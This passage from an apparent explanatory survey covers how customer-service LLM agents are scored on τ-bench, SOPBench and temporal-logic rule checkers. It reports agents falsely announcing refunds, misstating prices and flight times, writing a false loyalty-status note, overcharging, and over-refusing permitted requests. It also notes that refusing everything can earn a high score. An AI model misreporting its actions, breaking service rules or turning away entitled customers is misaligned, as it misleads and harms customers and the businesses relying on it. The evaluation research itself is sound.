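$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no failure. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at a task:

- For $k=1$, three of the four attempts succeeded, so the estimate is 0.75.
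- For $k=2$, there are six possible pairs, and three of them avoid the failed attempt, so the estimate is 0.5.
- For $k=4$, the only group includes the failure, so the estimate is 0.

The estimate is rough when $n$ is small, since one more success would have raised the last figure from 0 to 1.

The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that *at least one* of $k$ attempts succeeds. It rises with $k$, while pass^k falls. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic reports that pass@k on the web-browsing test WebArena rises from 68.0% for one attempt to 74.0% for five. Pass@k is useful if someone can pick out the successful attempt afterwards, as a programmer can by running tests on the code, but an agent serving a hotel guest gets only one attempt.

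Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in pass^k. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 50%, while one with a 50% chance of solving each task has a pass^8 of about 0.4%. The first agent is much easier to use, because the business can send the requests that agent can't handle to a person.

GPT-4o was between the two. It solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

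Pass^k counts successes under the same reward, so it doesn't detect policy violations that the reward misses. An agent that never asks for confirmation but always produces the right records would have a perfect pass^k.

### Later versions and current scores

Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added mobile phone support, where the customer also has tools. To fix a mobile data problem, the agent may have to talk the customer through turning off airplane mode, which the simulated customer then does on a simulated phone. A program assembled 2,285 tasks from small faults like this, and Barres and colleagues selected 114 for the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 49% of the 114 and GPT-4.1 on 34%.

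For the telephone tasks, the code tests whether particular conditions hold at the end, such as whether the phone has service, instead of comparing the whole database with a correct copy. The policy often lays out troubleshooting procedures step by step, but the score depends only on those conditions, so an agent that skipped half the procedure and happened to find the fault would pass. The airline and retail tasks are still scored the older way, and *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes success there as requiring both the right database and the right information for the customer.

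τ³-bench added banking. In Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. GPT-5.2 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, and a model that received exactly the right documents still reached only 40%. There is also a voice version, in which the best agents scored between 26% and 38% under realistic phone conditions, against about 85% for text agents that reason before they answer. Sometimes the customer's "yes" to a cancellation got lost in background noise and the agent kept asking.

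The release also fixed older tasks, some of which had incorrect answers. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a study of model training, reports more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks.

The table compares the best result at each test's launch with the best on a later leaderboard. The agents did not all run under the same conditions.

| Test | Best at launch | Best on a later leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | 35.2% (GPT-4o) | 56% (o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
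| τ²-bench, telephone support | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99.1% (JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2) |
| τ³-bench, banking | about 25% (GPT-5.2) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) |

The original airline tasks are a poor way to rank models. On the Princeton leaderboard, whose newest models are from August 2025, GPT-5 scored 48%, below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That gap is only four tasks in a single run of 50, and *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 have known faults.

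The telecom tasks no longer separate the leading models either. The top three scores on Artificial Analysis' *𝜏²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent testing company, are 99.1%, 99.1% and 98.8%. A score of 99.1% means about one failure in 114 tasks. Two of the three models are labelled "Flash", a name developers usually give to smaller, faster versions.

Banking leaves more room for improvement. On Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, the top score is about double what Sierra reported in March, but the top three models are within 0.8 percentage points of each other. Harbor's *tau3-bench* page lists 375 tasks across the four domains. Subtracting the other three domains leaves slightly under 100 tasks for banking, so a gap of 0.8 points is less than one task. The test can still distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but probably not the first-ranked model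 from the third.

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the telephone tasks in its overall index with banking tasks, partly to separate the leading models better. By September, it had replaced the banking tasks with AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows in which an agent scores zero for a task if it breaks any "guardrail". GPT-6 Astra averages 68.5% with partial credit, but completes every objective without a violation in only 41.6% of the workflows.

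### Which rules leave a trace

A final-state check can detect a broken rule only if breaking it changes the records. The table sorts some airline and retail rules from τ-bench, along with the restaurant and hotel rules from earlier sections.

| Rule | What the final records show if the agent breaks it |
|---|---|
| Do not change a basic-economy flight | The changed flight |
| Book at most five passengers on one reservation | The sixth passenger |
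| Charge for bags beyond the free allowance | The wrong number of paid bags |
| Ask for the party size before booking a table | A wrong number, but only if the agent guessed wrong |
| Ask whether the customer wants travel insurance | Missing insurance, but only if the customer would have bought it |
| Book the hotel before the taxi | Usually nothing |
| List the details and get a "yes" before changing a booking | Nothing, if the customer wanted the change |
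| Establish the customer's identity first | Nothing, if the customer is who they claim to be |
| Name no hotels while more than ten match | Nothing |

Final-state checks are best at catching forbidden changes. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separated actions that change the database from those that do not. Each additional deviation in a database-changing action cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. For an agent with an 80% chance of success, a 92% cut in the odds lowers that chance to about 24%. Part of this effect comes from the scoring, since the reward depends mainly on the database.

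Rules that require an agent to ask the customer first are harder to test. An agent that always books for two without asking will still pass every task with a party of two. Designers can catch this more often by varying the party size and avoiding the values an agent is most likely to assume. For insurance, they can include customers who want it but will not bring it up themselves.

Comparing final records can't show whether the agent asked for confirmation. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes", but the database looks the same whether or not the agent did so. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn the full reward for a return that the customer never confirmed. Such a conversation is a "corrupt success", which means that it passes even though the agent broke a rule or misinformed the customer.

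Comparing final records cannot check whether an agent follows recommendation limits, because naming a hotel changes nothing in the database. In the four-turn restaurant conversation above, the agent listed three restaurants when 42 matched, but it could still go on to make a perfect booking.

The final records show whether an agent acted in the correct order only if the software makes the order affect them. In Sierra's banking example, the agent must freeze a card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit in the correct order, but its score depends on whether the database contains the correct updates at the end. If the tools accept the three actions in any order, an agent that issues the credit first may finish with the same records as one that follows the correct order.

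Software can expose a skipped step. Under one retail rule, the agent must collect all the items a customer wants to exchange before sending the exchange command, because the command works only once per order. In one failed conversation, GPT-4o exchanged the first item immediately and then could not exchange the second, so the mistake showed up in the records. A hotel could get a similar effect by having its taxi tool reject any request without a hotel booking reference.

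## Verifying the required steps and their order with code

An agent that orders a taxi to a hotel before booking the room can leave the same final records as one that books the room first. The two differ only in their action logs, which list the commands each agent sent and the responses it received, in order. A program can test the rule "Book the hotel before the taxi" by finding the taxi command in the log and checking the earlier entries for a confirmed hotel. Nobody has to judge the agent's replies, and the program returns the same verdict every time it reads the same log.

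A step check verifies that each required action happened, and in the required order. Unlike comparing final records, it requires somebody to turn each rule into code beforehand.

### How SOPBench works

Several research groups have used *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of customer-service agents that includes a step check. Its first version, *AgentOrca*, came out in March 2025. "SOP" stands for "standard operating procedure", which here means much the same as a service policy.

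Each task centres on one service action, the command that gives the customer what they want, such as booking a hotel room or transferring money. The policy attaches constraints to this action, conditions that must hold before the agent may carry it out. Every constraint has at least one checking action, a command the agent can use to find out whether the condition holds. For instance, a bank transfer requires a sufficient balance, which the agent can look up. Some checking actions have constraints of their own. If the agent must log the customer in before it can see the balance, it has to run three commands in order: log in, check the balance and make the transfer.

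Constraints combine in four ways. The examples in the table's middle column come from SOPBench's motor-vehicle office, and the booking examples are hypothetical.

| Type | Motor-vehicle office | Booking equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Single | The vehicle must have valid insurance before the agent renews its registration. | The agent must know the party size before it books a table. |
| And | The customer must be at least 16 and must have passed the knowledge test before the agent schedules a driving test. | The agent must know the day, the time and the party size. |
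| Or | The customer must give either a password or a social security number. | The agent must know either the pick-up time or the arrival time of a taxi. |
| Chain | The agent must verify that the customer has a registered vehicle, and then that the vehicle has insurance, before it renews the insurance. | The agent must find a free room, then read the price to the customer, then book. |

These types can nest, so a policy might require one of two forms of identification and then three further conditions.

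Li and colleagues wrote the tools and constraints by hand but automated the writing of tasks. They varied which constraints were met for a given service action. For example, booking a driving test has three constraints, on the customer's age, eligibility and time slot, so there are eight combinations, and only one permits the booking. GPT-4o wrote a customer request and a starting database to match a combination, and a program ran the task to confirm that it produced the expected outcome. Each task cost about $0.014 on average.

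While the agent works, a twin of the service runs beside it. The twin has the same tools and the same starting database, but its code enforces every rule, whereas the agent's copy would accept a forbidden command. A conversation passes only if it meets all of these conditions:

- No violations. The agent never carried out a service action whose constraints did not hold.
- Matching records. The final database is the same as the twin's.
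- Required checks. Each service action came after all the checking actions that it depends on.

Violations need their own test because some forbidden actions, such as reading a stranger's account details to a caller, leave the records untouched.

The required checks exist because an agent can reach the right outcome by guessing. Suppose a hotel gives late checkout only to members of its loyalty scheme, and the agent must look up the guest's membership first. An agent that grants late checkout without looking will be right if the guest happens to be a member, but it would do the same for a non-member. When the guest is a member, the constraint holds, and the records match because the twin would have granted the request too. The only evidence of the mistake is the missing look-up in the log.

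An agent can also guess correctly by refusing. Most combinations of constraints forbid the action, so the correct outcome of most SOPBench tasks is a refusal. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used a set of 819 tasks, and refusal was correct in 542 of them. An agent that refused every request without looking anything up would commit no violations, and its records would match the expected ones on all 542. It would score 66% unless the evaluation also tested for the required checks, which could lower its score.

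By default, the first version of the test gave the agent the customer's whole request in a single message, and the customer never spoke again. The agent could therefore check things only by looking them up in software, and the test could not show whether a booking agent would ask for a missing party size. Later runs, including those by Yu and colleagues, use a simulated customer who can answer a few questions.

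### SOPBench scores in 2025 and 2026

The first version had 663 tasks in five domains: banking, motor vehicles, libraries, healthcare and an online market. GPT-4o passed 69% of them. The other six models that attempted every task passed between 31% and 49%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the highest. Reasoning models were expensive, so Li and colleagues ran them only on healthcare, where o1 passed 92% and GPT-4o 74%. The most common error was a broken routine, where the agent did not take the required actions in the required way. When a simulated customer kept arguing for a forbidden action, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate in healthcare fell from 51% to 26%.

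The June 2025 version added universities and hotels, according to *FM SO.P* (2026), a study that trained models on such procedures. It has 167 tools and more than 900 tasks. Li and colleagues tested 18 models on it and found that reasoning models such as o4-mini-high did best, while other powerful models passed 30% to 50% of the tasks. The public release that Yu and colleagues used contains 830 tasks, including 195 in hotels, the largest domain.

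These scores are out of date. In July 2026, Yu and colleagues tested two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, with the policy in three forms. The official text is SOPBench's own prose. The compiled text is step-by-step pseudo-code that a program generated from the benchmark's rules, and it names the command for checking each constraint. The paged version gave the agent only the part of the pseudo-code it was working on. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model passed.

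| Tasks and form of the policy | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, official text | 70.4 | 85.6 |
| Bank, compiled text | 86.4 | 85.6 |
| Bank, paged | 92.8 | 88.8 |
| Hotel, compiled text | 89.2 | 82.1 |
| Hotel, paged | 92.3 | 87.2 |
| All seven domains, compiled text | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| All seven domains, paged | 92.9 | 91.1 |

Rewriting the policy, without changing the model, raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on the bank tasks by 16 points. At least for this model, much of the apparent failure to follow the policy came from how it was written. Yu and colleagues did not test the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may well score higher.

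Comparisons with 2025 need care. Yu and colleagues left out nine bank tasks, several of which a simulator fault had made impossible. If all nine count as failures, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's paged score falls from 92.8% to 86.6%. The software around the model also affects scores a great deal. When Yu and colleagues rescored the official GPT-4o results on their 125 bank tasks, the pass rate was 82.4%, well above the newer DeepSeek model's score with the same policy text. *ABSTRAL* (2026), a study of teams of agents, ran GPT-4o on 40 bank tasks and got only 50%. The choice of tasks may explain part of this gap, but 32 points is too large a difference to be chance alone.

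The pass rate also combines refusing forbidden requests with completing permitted ones, which a business would want to know about separately. With the paged policy, DeepSeek-V4-Flash refused all 86 forbidden bank requests but completed only 77% of the 39 permitted ones, so its failures left customers without something they were entitled to.

Yu and colleagues counted the bank failures that only the check on required steps caught, in which the agent broke no constraint and left the right records but ran the wrong sequence of commands. With the compiled and paged policies, none of the two newer models' 58 combined failures was of this kind. For GPT-4o-mini with the paged policy, 19 of 64 failures were, and Yu and colleagues observed that this model often went on checking after it had carried out the action. So for the newer models, the step check caught nothing on these tasks that the other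 conditions had missed. These results come from a single domain, and the compiled policy told the agents exactly which command to use for each check, so they are weak evidence about an agent that works from an ordinary written policy.

### A booking order as a graph

Suppose a travel company has the following booking order: the agent must have a confirmed hotel before it orders a taxi to that hotel, and it must get the pick-up time from the customer before it orders the taxi. SOPBench represents such rules as a directed graph, in which an arrow leads from each step to the step that depends on it:

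```
hotel h confirmed ───────────────┐
                                 ├──> taxi ordered to hotel h for time t
customer gives pick-up time t ───┘
```

This is an "and" constraint, because the taxi depends on both the hotel and the pick-up time. No arrow connects those two steps, so the agent may handle them in either order. A checker that compared the log with a single reference sequence would wrongly fail conversations that used the other order.

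For each taxi order in the log, the program reads the destination and time, then searches the earlier entries for a confirmed booking at that hotel and a customer message that gives that time. If either is missing, the log fails. Here are three hypothetical logs for a customer who wants to stay at Alder House and needs a taxi at six o'clock.

| | Log A | Log B | Log C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | Customer asks for a taxi at six | Customer asks for a taxi at six | Agent books Alder House; confirmed |
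| Entry 2 | Agent books Alder House; confirmed | Agent orders taxi to Alder House for six; confirmed | Agent orders taxi to Alder House for six; confirmed |
| Entry 3 | Agent orders taxi to Alder House for six; confirmed | Agent books Alder House; confirmed | Customer hears the time and says that six is fine |
| Hotel confirmed before taxi? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time given before taxi? | Yes | Yes | No |
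| Result | Pass | Fail | Fail |

All three logs end with the same room and the same taxi, so a final-state check would pass them all. If Alder House had been full, the agent in log B would have booked the customer a taxi to a hotel where they could not stay. The agent in log C guessed the time and learned only afterwards that the guess was right.

Small shortcuts in the program would let mistakes through. If it checked only for the name of the hotel command, it would accept a log in which the hotel refused the booking. If it ignored the destination, it would accept a taxi to the wrong hotel. And if the log contained only the agent's commands, the program could not catch the mistake in log C, because the taxi order includes a time whether or not the customer gave one. The log therefore has to include the customer's messages, and the check needs a way to recognise "around six, please" as a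 pick-up time.

### Rules in temporal logic

The graph covers what must come first. Policies also contain rules about what must happen later, or what must never happen after a certain event. Several systems from 2026 write all three kinds of rule in temporal logic and check agents' logs against them. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events, and computer scientists have used it since the 1970s to reason about programs. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) trace their rule language to DECLARE, a 2007 system that applies temporal logic to companies' records of their business processes.

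Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, give an example about business trips. The agent must check the distance between two cities, $x$ and $y$, before it books a train or a flight between them. They write this as

$$\neg(\text{train}(x,y) \lor \text{flight}(x,y)) \;\mathbf{W}\; \text{distance checked}(x,y).$$

$\neg$ means "not", and $\lor$ means "or". $\mathbf{W}$ ("weak until") means that the left side must stay true until the right side becomes true, or for the whole conversation if it never does. The formula requires the agent to check the distance before booking a train or a flight. It applies to each pair of cities separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

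The taxi rule has the same form. For every hotel $h$ and time $t$,

$$\big(\neg\text{taxi}(h,t) \;\mathbf{W}\; \text{hotel confirmed}(h)\big) \land \big(\neg\text{taxi}(h,t) \;\mathbf{W}\; \text{time given}(t)\big),$$

where $\land$ means "and". Log B breaks the left half and log C breaks the right half.

Two more operators cover most of the remaining rules. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every point from now on" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point from now on". The business-trip policy forbids flights of under 500 km, which becomes

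$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{short distance}(x,y) \to \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{flight}(x,y)\big).$$

Once the agent has learned that the distance is short, every later flight booking on that route breaks the rule.

An agent that does nothing satisfies every formula so far. If the customer wants a taxi and the policy permits one, the test also needs $\mathbf{F}\,\text{taxi}(h,t)$. Unlike with the other rules, nobody can tell that an agent has broken this one until the conversation ends. An agent breaks the ordering rule for taxis when it sends the taxi command, so software can also use that rule's formula to block the command before it takes effect.

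Formal rules do exactly what their authors wrote, which may not be what they meant. The taxi formula goes quiet as soon as the hotel confirms the booking. If the customer then cancels the room and the agent orders the taxi anyway, the log still passes, although the customer no longer has a room there. The designer would have to add

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{hotel cancelled}(h) \to (\neg\text{taxi}(h,t) \;\mathbf{W}\; \text{hotel confirmed}(h))\big),$$

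which restores the ban after every cancellation. A human clerk would not need to be told this.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on artificial procedures that required 2 to 50 commands. They sorted the rules into six groups, such as choosing the right branch, making the right number of calls and filling in the right values. Every model complied least with the rules on the overall order of the calls. The commands did arithmetic and had names like "tool_a", so the models could not rely on common sense about hotels or taxis. Agents may do better when the order makes obvious sense.

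Instead of a pass or a fail, Elkoussy and Perez calculate a score. Each rule $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all the rules}}.$$

This is useful for training because it rewards partial improvement. As a measure of compliance, it has the same weakness as an average rating out of five. An agent that breaks one of 30 equally weighted rules in every conversation still scores 0.97. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the choice of weights strongly affects the score.

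### Blocking a command before it runs

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) turned SOPBench's rules into temporal logic and used them to stop forbidden commands. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on 40 tasks in each of the seven domains. The table gives the percentage of permitted requests that the agent completed and of forbidden requests that the agent or the software around it blocked.

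| Set-up | Hotel: permitted / forbidden | Average of seven domains: permitted / forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 100 / 0 | 91 / 32 |
| Policy in the agent's instructions | 30 / 98 | 64 / 94 |
| A second LLM judges each command | 15 / 100 | 24 / 98 |
| Rules in code | 100 / 100 | 90 / 98 |

Without a policy, the agent carried out every hotel request, including the forbidden ones. With the policy in its instructions, it refused nearly all the forbidden requests but also turned away 70% of the customers it should have served. Across the seven domains, the agent's success on permitted requests fell from 87% to 18% as the number of constraints rose to ten or more.

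The result for rules in code is impressive but partly expected, because Xiao and colleagues derived their rules from the same published constraints that SOPBench uses to decide which requests to permit. Code that reproduces those constraints correctly should score close to 100%. The supervisor adds only about 0.14 seconds per task. The experiment shows that an agent can work well under such a supervisor, but not how well a hotel would do with rules that its own staff had translated from a handbook.

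Even deterministic code that works from a benchmark's own rules raises some false alarms. Xiao and colleagues replayed the rules over recorded conversations from 23 models. The rules wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe conversations for 19 of the models, and at most 4.5% for any model.

### Who writes the code

Programmers wrote booking policies as code before LLM agents could follow a policy written in prose. In AnyTOD, the 2022 system mentioned earlier, a language model keeps track of the conversation and a program recommends the agent's next actions. AnyTOD's developers wrote the program for MultiWOZ by hand. It guides the agent rather than grading it, but the same logic could be used to check the agent's steps. Either use requires someone to decide, for each domain, what the agent must know and do before it books.

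SOPBench doesn't show how much work it takes to turn a written policy into rules that code can check, because Li and colleagues defined the constraints and wrote the policy text to go with them. A restaurant usually has only the text. Yu and colleagues' program converts all 830 tasks in about a tenth of a second, but it starts from the benchmark's machine-readable rules, and they have not evaluated it on ordinary prose.

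Anand and colleagues start from a manual written in prose. One LLM translates it into formulas, and another invents example logs and labels each one as compliant or not. A program compares the formulas' results with the labels. When they differ, the first LLM revises the formulas or disputes the label, and a third LLM settles any dispute. Anand and colleagues note that agreement at the end does not prove that the formulas capture every requirement, and they cite research showing that even experts find this kind of translation difficult. If both models overlook the cancelled hotel, for example, the test logs will not reveal the gap. Xiao and colleagues have each formula translated back into plain language so that a person can review it, which seems sensible for a business whose managers do not read temporal logic.

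Some rules are hard to translate into code, even with care. Xiao and colleagues used only the 37 rules from τ²-bench's policies that a program could check from the names, contents and order of the agent's commands, and left out rules that depend on facts in the database. A program with access to the database could check many of those, as SOPBench's twin does, but rules about what the agent tells the customer are harder to check.

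Code can only partly check limits on recommendations. A program can take the number of matches from the log and search the reply for the names of hotels in the database. That would catch an agent that lists three hotels when forty match, but it would miss a hotel described only as "the big one opposite the station". A rule that requires the customer's explicit agreement is hard to check for the same reason. Customers agree in many different ways, and "yes, but make it Saturday" is not agreement to a Friday booking.

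One solution, used in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), is to have a language model label only whether a single statement is true at a given point in the log, then use a formula to determine whether the events came in a permitted order. The models labelled single statements very accurately. For a hotel, the model would decide only whether a particular message expresses agreement to the booking, and code would check that this message came before the booking command. *CXBench* (2026), a test for regulated industries such as banking and insurance, similarly uses code to check the order of steps and an LLM judge to assess the other evidence.

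An LLM judge or a person has to check anything that depends on tact. For example, a restaurant may want its agent to turn down a party of twelve without making them feel unwelcome, but the action log doesn't record whether the refusal was tactful.

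## Does a correct result show that the policy was followed?

If an agent orders the taxi before booking the hotel, a final-state check can pass the conversation while a step check fails it. Evaluators disagree about which check should decide whether the agent did its job.

### The case for scoring results

Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took." The company's engineers have found that agents regularly reach valid results in ways that a test's designers did not foresee. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, found a loophole in the policy during a flight-booking task in τ²-bench. It failed the task as written, although its solution served the customer better.

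That example doesn't fit the advice well, because τ²-bench scores its airline tasks mainly by their results. The designers had misjudged which results were acceptable, and a check of the final state relies on that same judgment. Anthropic's own sample test for a refund agent also covers more than results. It checks the refund record, requires the agent's commands to include an identity check, and has an LLM judge assess empathy and clarity.

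Checking the records does catch cases where the agent wrongly says it has completed a task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 τ²-bench conversations from eight model families. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail conversations, the agent's last message announced a refund or change that was not in the database. Advani calls this a false success. In a corrupt success, by contrast, the records are correct but the agent's conduct was improper.

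*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in practice, so evaluators need to know whether a success would survive a small change in the circumstances. A lucky guess that a hotel guest belongs to the loyalty scheme, for example, would be wrong if the guest were not a member. The paper is replying to a broader objection to scoring procedure, which it sums up as "a win is a win". According to this objection, an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has shown ability, and evaluators should not dictate its methods.

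### Six more conditions for a success

Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, measured how many successful runs also passed a check on procedure (*Beyond Task Completion*, 2026). They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, four times per task, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. They kept τ-bench's definition of success and added a second test, Procedure-Aware Evaluation. In this test, GPT-5 was given the policy, the task's correct answer and the full transcript, and judged yes or no on each of six conditions.

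The table explains the conditions. The breaches are hypothetical, and each would leave a restaurant's reservation book correct.

| Condition | What it requires | A breach in a restaurant booking |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions follow the rules. | Books without reading the details back |
| Policy faithfulness | What the agent tells the customer about the rules is true. | Promises to hold the table for 30 minutes when the rule is 15 |
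| Execution consistency | The agent's account of its actions matches what it did. | Claims to have checked another branch without looking |
| Data faithfulness | Prices, times and other facts match what the software returned. | Gives the wrong closing time |
| Intent adherence | The agent respects the customer's stated wishes and reads their details correctly. | Keeps offering outdoor tables to someone who wants to sit inside |
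| Question fulfilment | The agent answers every direct question or explains why it cannot. | Ignores a question about parking |

The new score multiplies the old one by all six answers:

$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}$$

$U$ is 1 if τ-bench counts the conversation as a success. The other factors follow the order of the table, and each is 1 if the agent met the condition and 0 otherwise, so a single breach makes the product 0. A conversation with $U = 1$ and $U' = 0$ is a corrupt success. The judge also rated tone, the handling of personal data and whether the agent used the right customer's account, but Cao and colleagues left these out of the product because all three agents scored perfectly on them.

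| Agent and tasks | Success rate | With all six conditions | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | pass^4 with all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Kimi, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mistral, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
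| Mistral, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The corrupt share is the drop divided by the original rate. For GPT-5 in retail it is

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.58}{0.79} \approx 0.27,$$

and for Mistral on the airline tasks it is $(0.40 - 0.09)/0.40 \approx 0.78$. The choice of score also affects which agent a shop would pick. In retail, Mistral leads Kimi by seven points on results alone and trails it by eleven once the six conditions apply.

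GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks correctly in all four attempts, but only 24% both correctly and without a breach in all four. If breaches had occurred at random among its successful attempts, the second figure would have been about $0.58 \times (0.58/0.79)^4$, or 17%. The actual figure of 24% is higher, which suggests that the breaches were concentrated in certain tasks.

Part of the drop comes from the number of conditions. If an agent meets each of the six conditions in 95% of its successes, independently of the others, it meets all six in only 74% ($0.95^6$) of its successes. Its corrupt share would then be 26%, almost the same as GPT-5's.

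GPT-5 also graded its own conversations. Cao and colleagues read the 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and upheld more than nine in ten, but this review could not find breaches that GPT-5 had missed in its own conversations. Missing its own breaches might explain some of GPT-5's lead over Kimi, but it is unlikely to explain the lead over Mistral, which is large on some conditions. According to the judge, Mistral met the data faithfulness condition in 45% of its airline conversations and GPT-5 in 99%.

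### How much of this was rule-breaking

The headline range, 27% to 78%, reflects six conditions, only one of which concerns whether the agent's actions complied with the policy. The others concern false statements, misread wishes and unanswered questions, so the range does not measure how often agents skip required steps. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed the 131 airline cases and broke down the errors by kind. They counted 178 errors, since one conversation can contain several kinds.

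| Condition broken | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 13 | 14 | 23 | 50 (28%) |
| Policy faithfulness | 11 | 22 | 25 | 58 (33%) |
| Data faithfulness | 2 | 8 | 27 | 37 (21%) |
| Execution consistency | 7 | 1 | 14 | 22 (12%) |
| Intent adherence or question fulfilment | 4 | 1 | 6 | 11 (6%) |

False statements about rules or data made up more than half of the errors. Actions that broke the policy made up 28% and occurred in 50 of the 131 conversations.

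Those 50 can also be compared with the total number of airline successes. Each agent had 200 airline conversations (50 tasks, four times each), of which about 120 were successes for GPT-5, 96 for Kimi and 80 for Mistral. The agent's actions broke the policy in roughly 11%, 15% and 29% of these successes, respectively. Across all three agents, the share is about 17%, while the share of corrupt successes is about 44%.

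Skipped steps are even rarer, at least among the errors that Cao and colleagues label as policy compliance. That label covers three kinds of error: carrying out a forbidden action, making a forbidden decision, and missing a required check. They do not count the three separately, but most of their examples are of the first two kinds, such as offering compensation to a customer who did not qualify or transferring someone to a human agent for no good reason.

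Two of Kimi's customers changed their flights and asked for the refund on a travel certificate. The software rejected the certificate, and Kimi sent the money to a gift card without asking them to confirm the change. The task's correct database happened to show the refund on the gift card too, so the records matched in both cases.

False statements and broken rules overlap more than the labels suggest. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) lists the rules in τ²-bench's airline instructions, one of which forbids the agent to give any information that did not come from the customer or the tools. An invented price breaks that rule. A business that cares about what its agent tells customers therefore has good reason to look at the larger figure, though that figure is misleading on the narrower question of whether the agent took the required steps.

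Agents that reach the correct result do seem more likely to have followed the policy. The judge found policy violations in 16% of all GPT-5's airline conversations, 23% of Kimi's and 64% of Mistral's. Subtracting those in successful conversations leaves violations in about 24%, 31% and 88% of the failed ones, two to three times the rates among successes. Some of this difference arises because the judge could see the correct answer and probably treated many wrong database changes as violations. For Mistral, correct records would still have been poor evidence of compliance, since more than a quarter of its successes included an action against the policy.

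### Harmless breaches and costly ones

Because the score is a product, a trivial breach lowers it as much as a serious one. In one listed error, Kimi made a categorical statement about cancellation without referring to the policy. In another, Mistral charged a customer $209 for an upgrade after the customer had agreed to pay $69. Either error is enough to disqualify a conversation. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting breaches by risk.

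Those who score results can fairly reply that some violations harm nobody. Sharma and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, although they set out to show the opposite. They had a language model extract rules from the agents' instructions and check τ²-bench conversations against them. Of the 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned full marks, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. But in 449 of the 723 violations across all of that model's conversations, the agent had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The instructions forbid this, though it need not affect the outcome and a customer would hardly notice.

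In another 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic itself when the rules required it to use a calculator tool. Sharma and colleagues concede that this can look like "a feature rather than a bug" when the answer is correct. They suggest that designers separate mandatory rules from advisory ones.

The serious cases show why correct records are not enough. Kimi booked a flight correctly but told the customer it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m., an error that would mean six extra hours of waiting at the airport. Another customer falsely claimed to be a gold member of the airline's loyalty scheme. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed regular membership, but still wrote "Gold member" in its note to the human agent who took over. GPT-5 got full marks because the correct outcome was an unchanged database, even though the false note could lead to compensation the customer was not entitled to.

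Some rules also matter even when breaking them does no harm in a particular conversation. A restaurant agent that never reads bookings back will usually cause no trouble, but the rule is there to catch occasional mistakes, such as a booking entered for Thursday when the customer meant Friday. The rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message offers no comparable protection, so a test could reasonably ignore it or give it very little weight.

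### Successes by accident

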